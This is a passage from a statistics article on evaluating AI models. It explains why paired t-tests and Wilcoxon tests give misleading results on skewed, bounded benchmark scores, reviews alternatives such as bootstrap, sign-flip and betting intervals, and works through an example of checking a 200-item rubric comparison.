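Repeated attempts can produce these shapes. Suppose model A solves the same 95% of items on every attempt and never solves the rest, while model B has a 95% chance of solving any item on each attempt. With one attempt per item, their scores follow the same distribution, so the paired differences are symmetric, and the t-test has a false positive rate of about 3% on 30 items. With eight attempts per item, A's pass rates are still 0 or 1 but B's cluster around 0.95, and the false positive rate rises to about 21%.

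Averaging the attempts within each item still gives the right n, but it removes the random variation between attempts that made the two models' scores look alike, leaving the difference in shape. More attempts per item cannot help, because the uncertainty is about how often A is given an item that it can never solve.

Judge ratings can also have the same average but different distributions. Suppose A gets a 5 on 95% of items and a 1 on the rest, while B gets a 5 on 80% and a 4 on 20%. Both average 4.8. If A's failures are unrelated to B's ratings, a t-test on 30 items has a false positive rate of about 19%, and nearly all the false positives favour A.

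Rubric marks can take either form, depending on the weights. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes software that adds up the weights of the criteria an answer meets, divides by the total of the positive weights and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A model that always misses only one criterion, worth 1 point out of 20, scores 0.95 every time. Criteria can also have negative weights to penalize specified faults. On the same rubric, a 20-point penalty would reduce an otherwise perfect answer to 0.

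### Why no fixed sample size is enough

The example extends to any number of items. Let A score 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise, and let B always score 1 − p, so that the averages are equal. The chance that A has no failures in n items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now pick any false positive rate c below 100% and set

p = 1 − c^(1/n).

A then has no failures with probability c, and whenever this happens, the t-test reports that A is better. The test's false positive rate is therefore at least c, even though every score lies between 0 and 1. The table shows how rare A's failures must be.

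| Items | For a false positive rate of 50% | For a false positive rate of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 item in 44 | 1 in 285 |
| 100 | 1 in 145 | 1 in 950 |
| 500 | 1 in 722 | 1 in 4,750 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 14,400 | 1 in 94,900 |

So no sample size, whether 30 or 10,000, makes the t-test valid for all bounded scores. By the central limit theorem, the false positive rate for any one pair of models approaches 5% as n grows. But the n at which it gets close depends on p, which the evaluator doesn't know, and any n chosen in advance is far too small for some pairs of models.

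Canay gives a one-sided version of this proof for values between −1 and 1, the range of paired differences between scores from 0 to 1. Romano (2004) had already reported in *On Non‐parametric Testing, the Uniform Behaviour of the t‐test, and Related Problems* that the t-test's worst-case false positive rate is 100% at every sample size for most families of distributions that don't assume a particular shape. Rescaling the scores doesn't solve the problem, because Novak (2022) shows in *On the T-test* that the t-distribution can be a poor approximation even among bounded distributions that all have a variance of 1.

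### Unbounded data and the value of a known range

The problem is worse for unbounded data, where no other test can replace the t-test. In *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, Bahadur and Savage (1956) considered families of distributions that include every possible mean and every mixture of their members. If a test's false positive rate is at most 5% across such a family, its power is also at most 5%, however large the true difference.

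Their argument resembles the rare-failure example. Any distribution with a mean above zero can be given a mean of zero by mixing in one sufficiently negative value, with a probability so small that samples of size n almost never contain it. Nearly all samples still look as they did before, so a test that detected the original lead will also report a lead after the change, when none exists.

This result does not apply to benchmark scores because they are bounded, so one failure can lower the average by only a limited amount. To cancel a steady lead of 5 points, A has to fail completely on about 5% of items, and at that rate 59 items without a failure would be unlikely (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%). Valid tests for bounded scores therefore exist, but they have to use the known range, which the t-test does not use.

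The known range also keeps the false lead small in the rare-failure example. With 500 items, the false positive rate reaches 90% only if A fails on at most one item in 4,750, which makes the false lead at most 0.02 percentage points. An evaluator who looks at the size of the lead as well as the p-value would dismiss it. False leads are dangerous with 30 to 100 items, where they can be several points and look worth reporting.

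Canay also gives a condition that makes the t-test reliable. For some δ above zero, the average of |D − μ|^(2+δ), divided by σ^(2+δ), must stay below a fixed limit M, where D is a paired difference, μ its mean and σ its standard deviation. With δ = 1, this ratio is what Dalén used in place of the skewness. Once M is fixed, a single sample size can be large enough for every distribution that meets the condition. In the rare-failure example the ratio is about 1/√p, so a limit of 10 means assuming that A fails on at least 1% of items.

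A threshold for n therefore depends on an assumption about how rare the worst failures can be. The sample can't reliably show whether that assumption holds, because the t-test gives misleading results when the sample happens to contain none of those failures.

Romano adds that symmetry alone doesn't make the t-test uniformly accurate, even for scores in a fixed range. But it limits the false positive rate much more than equal averages alone, which allow rates up to 100%. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded values can stray from its expected value, implies that with 30 or more symmetric differences the rate cannot exceed about 30%. The rates for disagreements between two equally accurate models were mostly below 5%.

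### How artificial is the example?

An evaluator could object that real models never behave like A and B. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect* (Šimkovic and Träuble, 2019) quotes a related observation from an earlier study. In many years of examining large datasets, the researchers had never found a condition that changed the spread of the scores but left the averages exactly equal.

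The problem also occurs when the averages differ, as they likely will. If B scored 0.90 on every item instead of 0.95, all the paired differences would shift by the same amount, so a 95% t interval for A's lead would still miss the true value in about 21% of samples of 30 items.

There is good evidence that some rare failures recur on the same items. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 variants each of several grade-school mathematics problems and ran three small models on them repeatedly. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors involved the fraction 2/7. A single value accounted for 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's errors on another problem and 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's on a third. The models often repeated the same error across attempts. Taking a majority vote over more attempts removed random errors and left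 the remaining failures more concentrated, just as averaging exposed A's consistent failures in the pass-rate example.

With a majority vote over 16 attempts, the estimated failure rates on one problem were 0.0614% for Qwen and 0.0254% for gpt-oss. These rates imply skewness of about −40 and −63, compared with −4.1 in the example. In 1,000 randomly chosen variants, Qwen would have no failures 54% of the time and gpt-oss 78%. Kim and colleagues left out model-problem pairs with too few observed failures to measure, so even rarer failures probably exist. But majority votes are scored right or wrong, so the differences between these two models' scores would still be symmetric if their accuracies were equal.

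Frontier models also fail repeatedly on particular items. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, grouped into 136 families of four close variants, with six attempts at each prompt. The five best models succeeded on 96% to 98% of attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, even a model at 98% would get all 16 attempts right (four on each variant in a family) only 72% of the time. The actual figures for the five models were 80.5% to 92.4%, so their failures must be concentrated in some families.

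At a success rate of 97%, the skewness of pass rates over six attempts would be −2.2 if failures occurred at random and −5.5 if every prompt always succeeded or always failed. The real values probably lie between these. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in a test panel had failed, so a random selection of easy questions would probably produce fewer failures and more skewed pass rates.

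A loss that is small on one metric can also be large on another. Kelly and colleagues also use the same six attempts to calculate the chance that at least one of four randomly chosen attempts is correct and the chance that all four are.

| Correct attempts out of six | Pass rate | At least one of four correct | All four correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
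| 4 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |

One failed attempt lowers the first score by 0.17, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third by 0.67. A reliable model scored by the third method will therefore have mostly perfect scores and a few very low ones, as A does.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) shows that prompts with no failures in a few attempts can still have different underlying failure rates.

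AI judges can also produce clustered scores, similar to B's nearly constant ones. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated answers on a deliberately odd scale from 6.2 to 7.2 and gave 7.0, equivalent to 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, 58.5% of the time. On a scale from 1.3 to 2.04, its most frequent rating was the maximum. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) reports that two Qwen models rated most solutions to research-level mathematics problems close to 10 out of 10, while two GPT-OSS models used much more of the scale. The shape of the scores, and therefore the reliability of a t-test, can depend as much on the judge as on the models being compared.

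These studies document the two halves of the example separately, but a comparison is misleading only when one model has rare total failures and its rival has small, steady losses. That is plausible among strong models graded with a detailed rubric, but much less so in the middle of a scale. Rao and Callison-Burch compared research assistants on 65 questions with an average of 14 rubric criteria each. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Gemini's assistant averaged 0.69 and OpenAI's 0.62. The gap was 0.39 standard deviations, so a paired t-test would give t = 0.39 × √65 = 3.1 and a p-value of about 0.003, the same as their permutation test. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the permutation test's p-value was 0.219, so the choice of judge mattered far more than the choice of test.

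### Real differences that a ceiling hides

Near the ceiling, a t-test can also miss real differences. Suppose answer quality follows a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution, and a judge rates each answer from 1 to 5, with cutoffs at −3, −1, 1 and 3. Model A's distribution is centred at 0.8 and model B's at 0, so their average ratings are 3.39 and 3.00. With 50 separate answers per model, a t-test detects this difference about 56% of the time. If both models improve by 5 units, A is still 0.8 units ahead, but the average ratings are 4.93 and 4.86, and the test detects the difference only about 17% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 370 answers per model, compared with 86 before the improvement.

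Šimkovic and Träuble found the same pattern in a simulation study with 50 scores per group and 10,000 repetitions of each setting. They kept the underlying difference constant and moved both groups towards a bound. For most types of score, the t-test detected the difference less often as the groups got closer to the bound. The study also used an equivalence test and a Bayesian t-test, which can both support the absence of a difference. With ordered ratings near either end of the scale, both favoured the conclusion that the groups were the same.

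Other tests recovered some of the lost power, but none was best for every type of score. For continuous scores between 0 and 1, a t-test on log-odds, log(y/(1 − y)), which stretches the scale near its ends, had the most power. A rank-based test had up to 19 percentage points less, and the ordinary t-test had even less. For whole-number scores from 0 to 7, the rank-based test had up to 25 points more power than the log-odds version. For ordered ratings, all three performed about equally well. The study used separate groups, so these gaps may differ in size for paired comparisons. Arawjo's simulations are a closer guide to those.

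Whether such a miss is an error depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the evaluator only wants to compare average scores on this benchmark, it isn't an error, because the gap is smaller near the ceiling and the t-test should give less evidence of one. If the scores stand in for underlying ability, a non-significant result may only mean that the items were too easy. For example, the five best models in Kelly and colleagues' study all scored 100% when one success in 16 attempts at a family was enough, but differed by up to 12 points when all 16 had to succeed.

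Robustness studies that draw both groups from the same distribution cannot reveal problems caused by different shapes. Šimkovic and Träuble describe one that drew both groups from a pool of more than 140,000 scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness that runs from 3 to 15. Most patients scored near one end or the other. At a nominal 5%, the t-test's false positive rate was 1.8% with 10 patients per group and almost exactly 5% with 30. This supports the rule of thirty even with severe ceiling and floor effects, but only for groups with the same distribution, because the exchangeable null was true by design.

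A ceiling can make average scores differ between models with the same average quality. Suppose the quality of both models' answers is normally distributed with a mean of 0.80, but the standard deviation is 0.1 for the first model and 0.2 for the second. If the benchmark records anything above 1 as 1, the cap lowers the second model's average more, and the recorded averages are 0.799 and 0.783. With more items, a t-test becomes more likely to detect this gap, which is real in the recorded scores but doesn't reflect a difference in average quality.

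## Replacing the threshold: other tests, and how to check a comparison

An evaluator who gives up the n ≥ 30 rule still has to choose a test. Arawjo found no earlier research comparing the options across different kinds of score for evaluations with fewer than 100 items, so ran simulations to compare them.

### Simulations with 15 to 100 items

Arawjo simulated three kinds of scores. Right-or-wrong scores had pass rates from 2% to 98%. Continuous scores between 0 and 1 had 14 distribution shapes, some with 70% of the values at exactly 0 or 1. Ratings from 1 to 5 had 13 shapes, including some concentrated at the top of the scale. Arawjo also varied how closely the two models' scores were related, and drew small samples from real benchmark results.

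The next table gives average false positive rates for paired tests at the 5% level on 20 to 100 simulated items, with the rate for the worst single setting in brackets.

| Test | Right or wrong | Continuous | Ratings 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 2.8% (8.3%) | 4.9% (9.7%) | 4.7% (9.0%) |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | 2.7% (8.3%) | 4.8% (9.7%) | 4.1% (8.7%) |
| Sign-flip permutation | 1.0% (5.3%) | 4.8% (9.3%) | 2.7% (8.0%) |
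| McNemar mid-p | 1.9% (7.7%) | – | – |
| Percentile bootstrap | 2.9% (11.0%) | 6.6% (13.3%) | 5.7% (12.7%) |

The paired t-test does well here, even with 20 items. Its poor results in the worst settings are probably noise. Arawjo simulated 300 samples per setting, and among several hundred settings, a test with a true error rate of exactly 5% would be expected to show about 9% in one of them. The bootstrap's 13% is too high for noise to explain.

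These results are weaker evidence for the t-test than they appear. To create real data with no difference between the models, Arawjo randomly swapped the two models' scores on each item. This makes the models exchangeable, so the differences between their scores become symmetric. In the rare-failure example, swapping would turn A's steady lead of 0.05 on most items into a random ±0.05, and the t-test's 21% false positive rate on 30 items would disappear. The synthetic comparisons have the same limitation, because the two models' score distributions have the same shape and differ at most by a shift. The simulations therefore support the t-test for models that fail in similar ways, but they don't test it on models whose scores have equal averages and differently shaped distributions.

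Arawjo's intervals faced a harder test because they also had to cover real differences. The table shows average coverage for the difference between two models on 15 to 100 simulated items, again with the worst setting in brackets.

| 95% interval | Right or wrong | Continuous | Ratings 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 78.1% (1.0%) | 93.4% (82.3%) | 93.2% (70.3%) |
| Bootstrap-t | 76.0% (3.0%) | 94.6% (85.3%) | 93.8% (37.3%) |
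| t interval | – | 94.9% (86.7%) | 94.7% (74.0%) |
| Logit-t | – | 95.0% (86.7%) | 95.0% (89.0%) |
| Bayesian normal model | – | 96.7% (86.3%) | 95.2% (87.3%) |
| Bonett–Price | 97.9% (91.7%) | – | – |

The averages for right-or-wrong scores are very low partly because Arawjo chose extreme settings. On real right-or-wrong results, the percentile bootstrap covered the true difference 83% of the time with 15 items and 95.5% with 100. Pairing also helps the t interval a great deal. For a single model's mean on continuous scores, which involves no pairing, the t interval's coverage averaged 91.4% and fell to 37.6% in the worst setting.

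From these results Arawjo derived the defaults in evalstats:

| Score | Interval for one model | Interval for a difference | Test of a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | Wilson | Bonett–Price | McNemar mid-p |
| Continuous, 0 to 1 | Logit-t | Logit-t | Wilcoxon |
| Ratings, 1 to 5 | Logit-t | Bayesian normal model | Wilcoxon |

The Wilcoxon recommendation is the least convincing of these. Arawjo prefers the test because it is slightly more cautious in small samples, makes no parametric assumptions and is widely known. But the t-test controlled false positives about equally well and detected slightly more real differences (72.9% against 69.6% on real continuous scores). It also tests the mean, which the Wilcoxon test does not.

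Arawjo's advice on comparing several models at once also uses a threshold of 30 items. At or above it, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure, which resamples the data to limit the chance of any false positive across all the comparisons. Below it, Shaffer's procedure, which adjusts the individual p-values, is safer. This threshold comes from simulations of the method concerned. If any model has fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures, Arawjo advises using Shaffer's procedure whatever the sample size.

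None of these methods can correct for a biased judge. Arawjo had six language models grade 860 student essays on four topics and averaged their grades. A test for a difference between topics gave p = 0.0002 on those grades, but p = 0.47 on trained human raters' scores for the same essays. Arawjo addresses this with prediction-powered inference, which estimates the judge's bias from a random subset of items that people have also graded and adds the uncertainty of that estimate to the result. With 30 human grades per topic, the corrected test gave p = 0.31.

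### Flipping signs

The sign-flip permutation test dates to Fisher in 1935, according to *Nonparametric methods controlling the median of the false discovery proportion* (2025). The evaluator computes the mean paired difference, then recomputes it many times, giving each difference a random sign. The p-value is the share of sign patterns whose mean is at least as far from zero as the observed one. With n items there are 2ⁿ patterns. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, uses all of them for up to 20 tasks and a random sample of 100,000 for 36 tasks.

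On right-or-wrong scores, the test treats each disagreement as equally likely to favor either model, so it is identical to the exact McNemar test. On graded scores, it is exact if the differences are symmetric around zero. The code-editing study says its null hypothesis implies this symmetry, but its stated question is about the mean difference, and differences can average zero without being symmetric.

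*Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions* (2019) proves that, even without symmetry, the false positive rate of a sign-flip test approaches its intended level as n grows, including for very skewed data. *Exact Inference in Fixed-Effect Regressions with Concentrated Identifying Variation* (2026) gives a condition for this in regressions: no single contribution keeps a large share of the total variance as n grows.

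The central limit theorem gives the t-test much the same justification, and the two tests are closely related. Flipping signs leaves the squared differences unchanged, so ranking the sign patterns by their mean or by their t-statistic gives the same order. In the earlier example with paired differences of −0.1 and +0.4, the two tests reach the same decision for every possible sample of 30 items, so their false positives are equally lopsided. Replacing the t-test with a sign-flip test therefore doesn't protect against skew.

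For models tested on separate items, the equivalent method shuffles the model labels. Hesterberg warns that this fails if the two populations have different variances. *Randomization Inference* (2024) describes a simple improvement, which is to compare t-statistics instead of raw differences. The test is still exact when the two distributions are identical, and it is approximately right in large samples when only their means are equal. In the paper's simulations, using t-statistics avoided the excess false positives that raw differences produced.

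Chandrahas includes both sign flipping and label shuffling in evalci. To demonstrate it, Chandrahas took the published accuracies of nine models on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions, and rebuilt a list of right and wrong answers for each model. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after a correction for all 36 possible comparisons. These gaps, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, would each have been significant without the correction, so the choice of test hardly affected the result. A paired test on per-item results might have separated more of the models.

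### Ranks, and a hypothesis that is not about the mean

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the nonzero paired differences by absolute size, with the smallest ranked 1. It then adds the ranks of the positive differences and compares the total with what random signs would produce. A very large difference counts only as the highest rank, so one extreme value cannot dominate the result.

Many guides recommend this test whenever scores are not normal, as the Spark-LLM-Eval guidelines do. But it discards the sizes of the differences, and the mean depends on them. *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (2026), a critique aimed at research on search engines, explains that the test's real null hypothesis is a mean of zero together with symmetry. If the symmetry fails, the error does not fade as n grows. The −0.1 and +0.4 example shows how bad this can get, although the two models have exactly equal averages:

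| Items | Wilcoxon false positive rate | Paired t-test false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 43% | 5.3% |
| 100 | 74% | 5.8% |
| 300 | 99% | about 5% |

In the Wilcoxon test, B's wins on most items count as evidence that B is better. That may be acceptable to an evaluator who only cares how often B beats A, but it is not evidence of a higher average score. According to *The robusTest package* (2022), the test isn't reliable for the median either, because its calibration for a median of zero also depends on symmetry. *Time for a change* (2016) acknowledges that researchers comparing machine-learning classifiers commonly skip the check for symmetry, and it skips the check too. It adds that passing the check would not prove symmetry.

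The code-editing study repeats each sign-flip test with the Wilcoxon test, on the grounds that a conclusion is more credible if it holds under both. This helps guard against outliers, but it cannot reveal a problem with symmetry, because both tests assume symmetry.

The objection doesn't apply to right-or-wrong scores. The nonzero differences are all the same size, so they share one rank, and the Wilcoxon statistic reduces to McNemar's z. This explains why the Wilcoxon test worked on such scores, which Arawjo found odd.

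Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, replaced one test with the other on real results. They had 15 models' answers to MMLU questions in 57 subjects, with each question asked using 100 different prompts, and they sampled 100 questions per subject. For each model, they computed an interval for its rank by counting how many other models were significantly better or worse. They repeated this using single answers (570,000), prompts (100) and subjects (57) as the unit.

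Replacing the paired t-test with the Wilcoxon test changed the rank intervals only when subjects were the units. For single answers, the two tests are nearly the same calculation. Each prompt's score averages 5,700 answers, so the differences between prompts are probably close to normal. Subjects vary much more, and one model's lead may come from a few subjects in which it is far ahead. Subjects are the right units for anyone who wants to know how the models would rank on new subjects. The choice of test therefore mattered in the most useful of the three analyses, even though its n of 57 satisfies the n ≥ 30 rule.

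The study doesn't establish which set of intervals is correct. Neuhof and Benjamini recommend the Wilcoxon test when the differences may not be symmetric, but without symmetry it is no longer a test of the mean. If the two tests give different results, a plot of the 57 differences would be more informative than either p-value.

### Two kinds of bootstrap

Hesterberg recommends resampling for skewed data, while Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. These positions are easier to reconcile if we consider each resampling method separately.

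The bootstrap draws n observations from the sample with replacement, thousands of times. The percentile bootstrap computes the mean of each resample and takes the middle 95% of those means as the interval. Hesterberg shows that this interval is too narrow in small samples. For symmetric data, it is like using the normal cutoff instead of the t cutoff, with a standard deviation that is slightly too small. Such an interval misses the true mean on each side 4.8% of the time with 10 observations and 3.0% with 40, instead of 2.5%. Hesterberg calls it "backward" that people use the bootstrap for small samples and classical methods for large ones. For exponential data, the ordinary t interval is more accurate than the percentile bootstrap up to 34 observations.

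The bootstrap-t replaces the reference curve. For each resample, the evaluator computes

t* = (x̄* − x̄)/SE*,

where x̄* and SE* are the resample's mean and standard error and x̄ is the original mean. The distribution of t* then takes the place of the t-distribution. If q_lo and q_hi cut off its lowest and highest 2.5%, the interval runs from x̄ − q_hi × SE to x̄ − q_lo × SE. This captures the link between the mean and the standard deviation that distorts the ordinary t-test. For Verizon's 1,664 repair times, the t interval extends 0.70 hours either side of the mean, but the bootstrap-t interval extends 0.65 below and 0.76 above. The percentile interval makes only about a third of this correction.

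Hesterberg's figures of 101 observations for the bootstrap-t and nearly 5,000 for the t interval come from exponential data, which are continuous. The bootstrap-t can fail on coarse scores near a ceiling. If 29 of 30 differences are equal and one is not, 36% of resamples leave out the odd one, so their standard error is zero and t* is undefined. This probably explains why the bootstrap-t's coverage fell to 37% in Arawjo's worst setting for ratings and 3% in the worst setting for right-or-wrong scores. On continuous scores, its coverage averaged 94.6%, close to the t interval's.

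Hesterberg and Arawjo both warn against the percentile bootstrap in small samples, but Hesterberg's argument for the bootstrap-t applies to data unlike those in Arawjo's worst settings. The bootstrap-t is a good choice with a few hundred finely graded differences, including several dozen from the long tail, but a poor one with fewer than 100 coarse scores.

Hesterberg also describes a shortcut that needs no resampling. Johnson's corrected statistic is

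t + γ(2t² + 1)/(6√n),

where γ is the estimated skewness. It needed 220 observations to meet the same standard on exponential data, but the formula misbehaves when the skewness is large, because beyond a certain point a larger t gives a smaller corrected value.

The evalci library offers a bootstrap test that subtracts the mean difference from every difference, making the average zero, and then resamples. Hesterberg advises against shifting skewed data this way. The alternative, which Hesterberg calls bootstrap tilting, keeps the observed values and changes their probabilities until the mean is zero. Because no score is shifted, all scores stay within the possible range.

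### Intervals for particular kinds of score

The Bonett–Price interval corrects comparisons of paired right-or-wrong scores by adding one imaginary disagreement in each direction. It assumes that items are independent but assumes nothing about the accuracies. Its coverage stayed above 90% in all of Arawjo's settings, but the intervals were too wide. In one of Arawjo's examples, eight prompts were compared on 20 items. After adjustment for all 28 comparisons, at least one Bonett–Price interval missed the true difference in only 0.6% of draws, while at least one bootstrap interval missed it in about 90%. But the Bonett–Price method could rule out the worst prompt only 3% of the time with 20 items, compared with 97% with 80 items.

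The logit-t interval converts a mean between 0 and 1 to log-odds, applies a t interval there and converts the limits back. This keeps the limits between 0 and 1 and stretches the interval away from the ceiling, which helps greatly with a single model's mean. A difference between two models must first be rescaled so that −1 becomes 0 and +1 becomes 1. A small lead then lies near 0.5, where the log-odds curve is almost straight, so the transformation changes little. In Arawjo's paired simulations with continuous scores, the logit-t interval was only about 1% narrower than the ordinary t interval. It gives almost no protection against a few rare failures in an otherwise close comparison.

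Bayesian models add prior information instead. For ratings, Arawjo uses a prior that counts as one observation at the middle of the scale, plus a guess about the spread, so the interval never has zero width. The model still assumes that the differences are normally distributed, and the prior has little effect with 100 items. For right-or-wrong scores, Bowyer and colleagues' paired model puts priors on both accuracies and on the correlation between the models. Arawjo found that its intervals covered the true difference 97.4% of the time, slightly less often than Bonett–Price in the worst setting, and took about 80 times longer to compute. Its performance deteriorated beyond about 125 items, so unlike most methods here, it needs a maximum sample size.

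### Guarantees at every sample size

Some methods use the known score range to guarantee coverage at every n. *STaR-Bets* (2025) cites the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval as the classic example for right-or-wrong scores. For graded scores, the oldest is Hoeffding's interval, which *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) places at the start of this line of work. Its width depends only on the range and n. For 200 paired differences between −1 and 1, it extends 19 points either side of the mean, which is too wide to be useful for comparing strong models.

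Empirical Bernstein intervals also use the observed variance, so they shrink when the differences are small, but they remain wide. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) gives the limiting half-width of one standard version, multiplied by √n, as σ√(2 log(4/α)). At the 95% level that is 2.96σ, compared with 1.96σ for a normal interval, so even in very large samples the interval is about 50% wider.

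Betting methods are the most promising. To test whether the mean difference is m, we imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each item in turn. A bet of size λ multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ(d − m), where d is the next difference and λ is small enough that wealth can never become negative. If the true mean is m, no strategy makes a profit on average, so the probability that wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The 95% confidence interval consists of all values of m for which the gambler's wealth never reached 20.

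The t-test lacks this protection in the rare-failure example. If A leads by 0.05 on each of 30 items, a gambler betting against equal averages can stake at most λ = 1, because the next difference might be −1. The gambler's wealth therefore grows by at most 5% per item, to 4.3. Reaching 20 would take 62 such items, slightly more than the 59 needed to make a 5% failure rate implausible.

*Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) names Gaffke's interval, a randomised method from 2005, as the previous best in practice for independent data, and STaR-Bets as the best when observations may depend on earlier ones. It introduces a betting interval intended to be as efficient as the normal interval in large samples. For now, evaluators can use these methods as a second check. If a lead is significant under a betting test, that result does not depend on assumptions about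 rare failures, but the test will miss many real leads.

### Checking a comparison of 200 rubric scores

Suppose an evaluator grades two models on 200 items with a 20-point rubric, converted to scores from 0 to 1. On 130 items, model A scores 1 and model B loses one rubric point and scores 0.95. On 67 items, both score 1. On the other three, A scores 0.20 and B scores 1. A averages 98.8% and B averages 96.75%, so A leads by 2.05 percentage points.

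The evaluator first identifies the independent unit. Each item here has its own source document and each model attempted it once, so n is 200. If the items came from 20 documents, n would be 20 and the few-cluster corrections would apply.

The next step is to count the items on which the result depends. The three failures contribute 86% of the sum of squared differences, even though 133 differences are nonzero. The t-statistic is 2.78, and a fourth failure in place of a tie would have lowered it to 1.96, just below the cutoff of 1.97.

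The skewness of the paired differences is −7.4, and because it is negative, the t-test's errors favour A. By the first-order formula, a t-test on a population this skewed would need more than 15,000 items to keep the error rate in each tail between 2% and 3%. Johnson's correction doesn't help here, because with this skewness and sample size the corrected statistic can never exceed 1.35.

The fourth step is to simulate the planned test under a null hypothesis that resembles the data. The evaluator keeps the observed values (+0.05, 0 and −0.80) and raises the probability of a failure until the mean is zero. If the ratio of wins to ties stays the same, the failure rate must be 3.96%, or about eight failures in 200 items instead of three. The evaluator then draws 10,000 samples of 200 differences and runs the t-test on each. The simulated error rates would approach those given by binomial probabilities,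 under which the t-test wrongly finds A better in 6.7% of samples and B better in 0.8%.

If both rates had been close to 2.5%, the evaluator could have kept the t-test. Since they are not, the simulated samples can supply the p-value themselves. A t-statistic of 2.78 or more occurs in 2.8% of them, and doubling this for a two-sided test gives 0.057. The alternatives do much worse:

| Method | Two-sided p-value |
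|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 0.006 |
| Sign-flip permutation | 0.0005 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | below 10⁻²⁰ |
| t-statistic, simulated null | 0.057 |

The sign-flip test gives a smaller p-value than the t-test because random flips rarely give all three large differences the signs needed to produce an extreme mean. The Wilcoxon result mostly reflects A's 130 wins and three losses, which don't show whether the averages differ. A betting test is consistent with the simulation, since even the best constant bet against equal averages, chosen in hindsight, would turn 1 unit into only 7.7.

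The interval depends mainly on A's failure rate. Three failures in 200 items give an exact 95% interval of 0.31% to 4.32% for that rate. Each failure subtracts 0.80 and the small wins add about 3.3 points on average, so the gap lies between roughly −0.3 and +3.0 points, ignoring the much smaller uncertainty about the wins. The t interval (0.6 to 3.5 points) and the percentile bootstrap interval (about 0.4 to 3.3) both exclude zero.

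The evaluator can now report that A scored 2.05 points higher on average, with a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 3.0. A was slightly better on 130 items but failed badly on three, and those three failures are the reason for doubt about its lead. A reader who needs a reliable model may care more about them than about the average.

This check can miss rare failures because it uses only those that occurred in the sample. If A's true failure rate were 0.5%, A would have no failures in 37% of samples of 200 items. In those samples, the skewness would be about −0.6, which looks harmless, while the true skewness would be about −11. The simulated null would contain no failures either, because resampling cannot produce a value that the sample lacks.

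The evaluator should therefore add possible failures to the calculation by hand. If A has no failures in 200 items, its failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, by the same 3/n limit that applies to safety tests. If each failure lowers an item's score by 0.80, that rate would lower A's average by 1.2 points, so a lead smaller than that is not secure, whatever the p-value.
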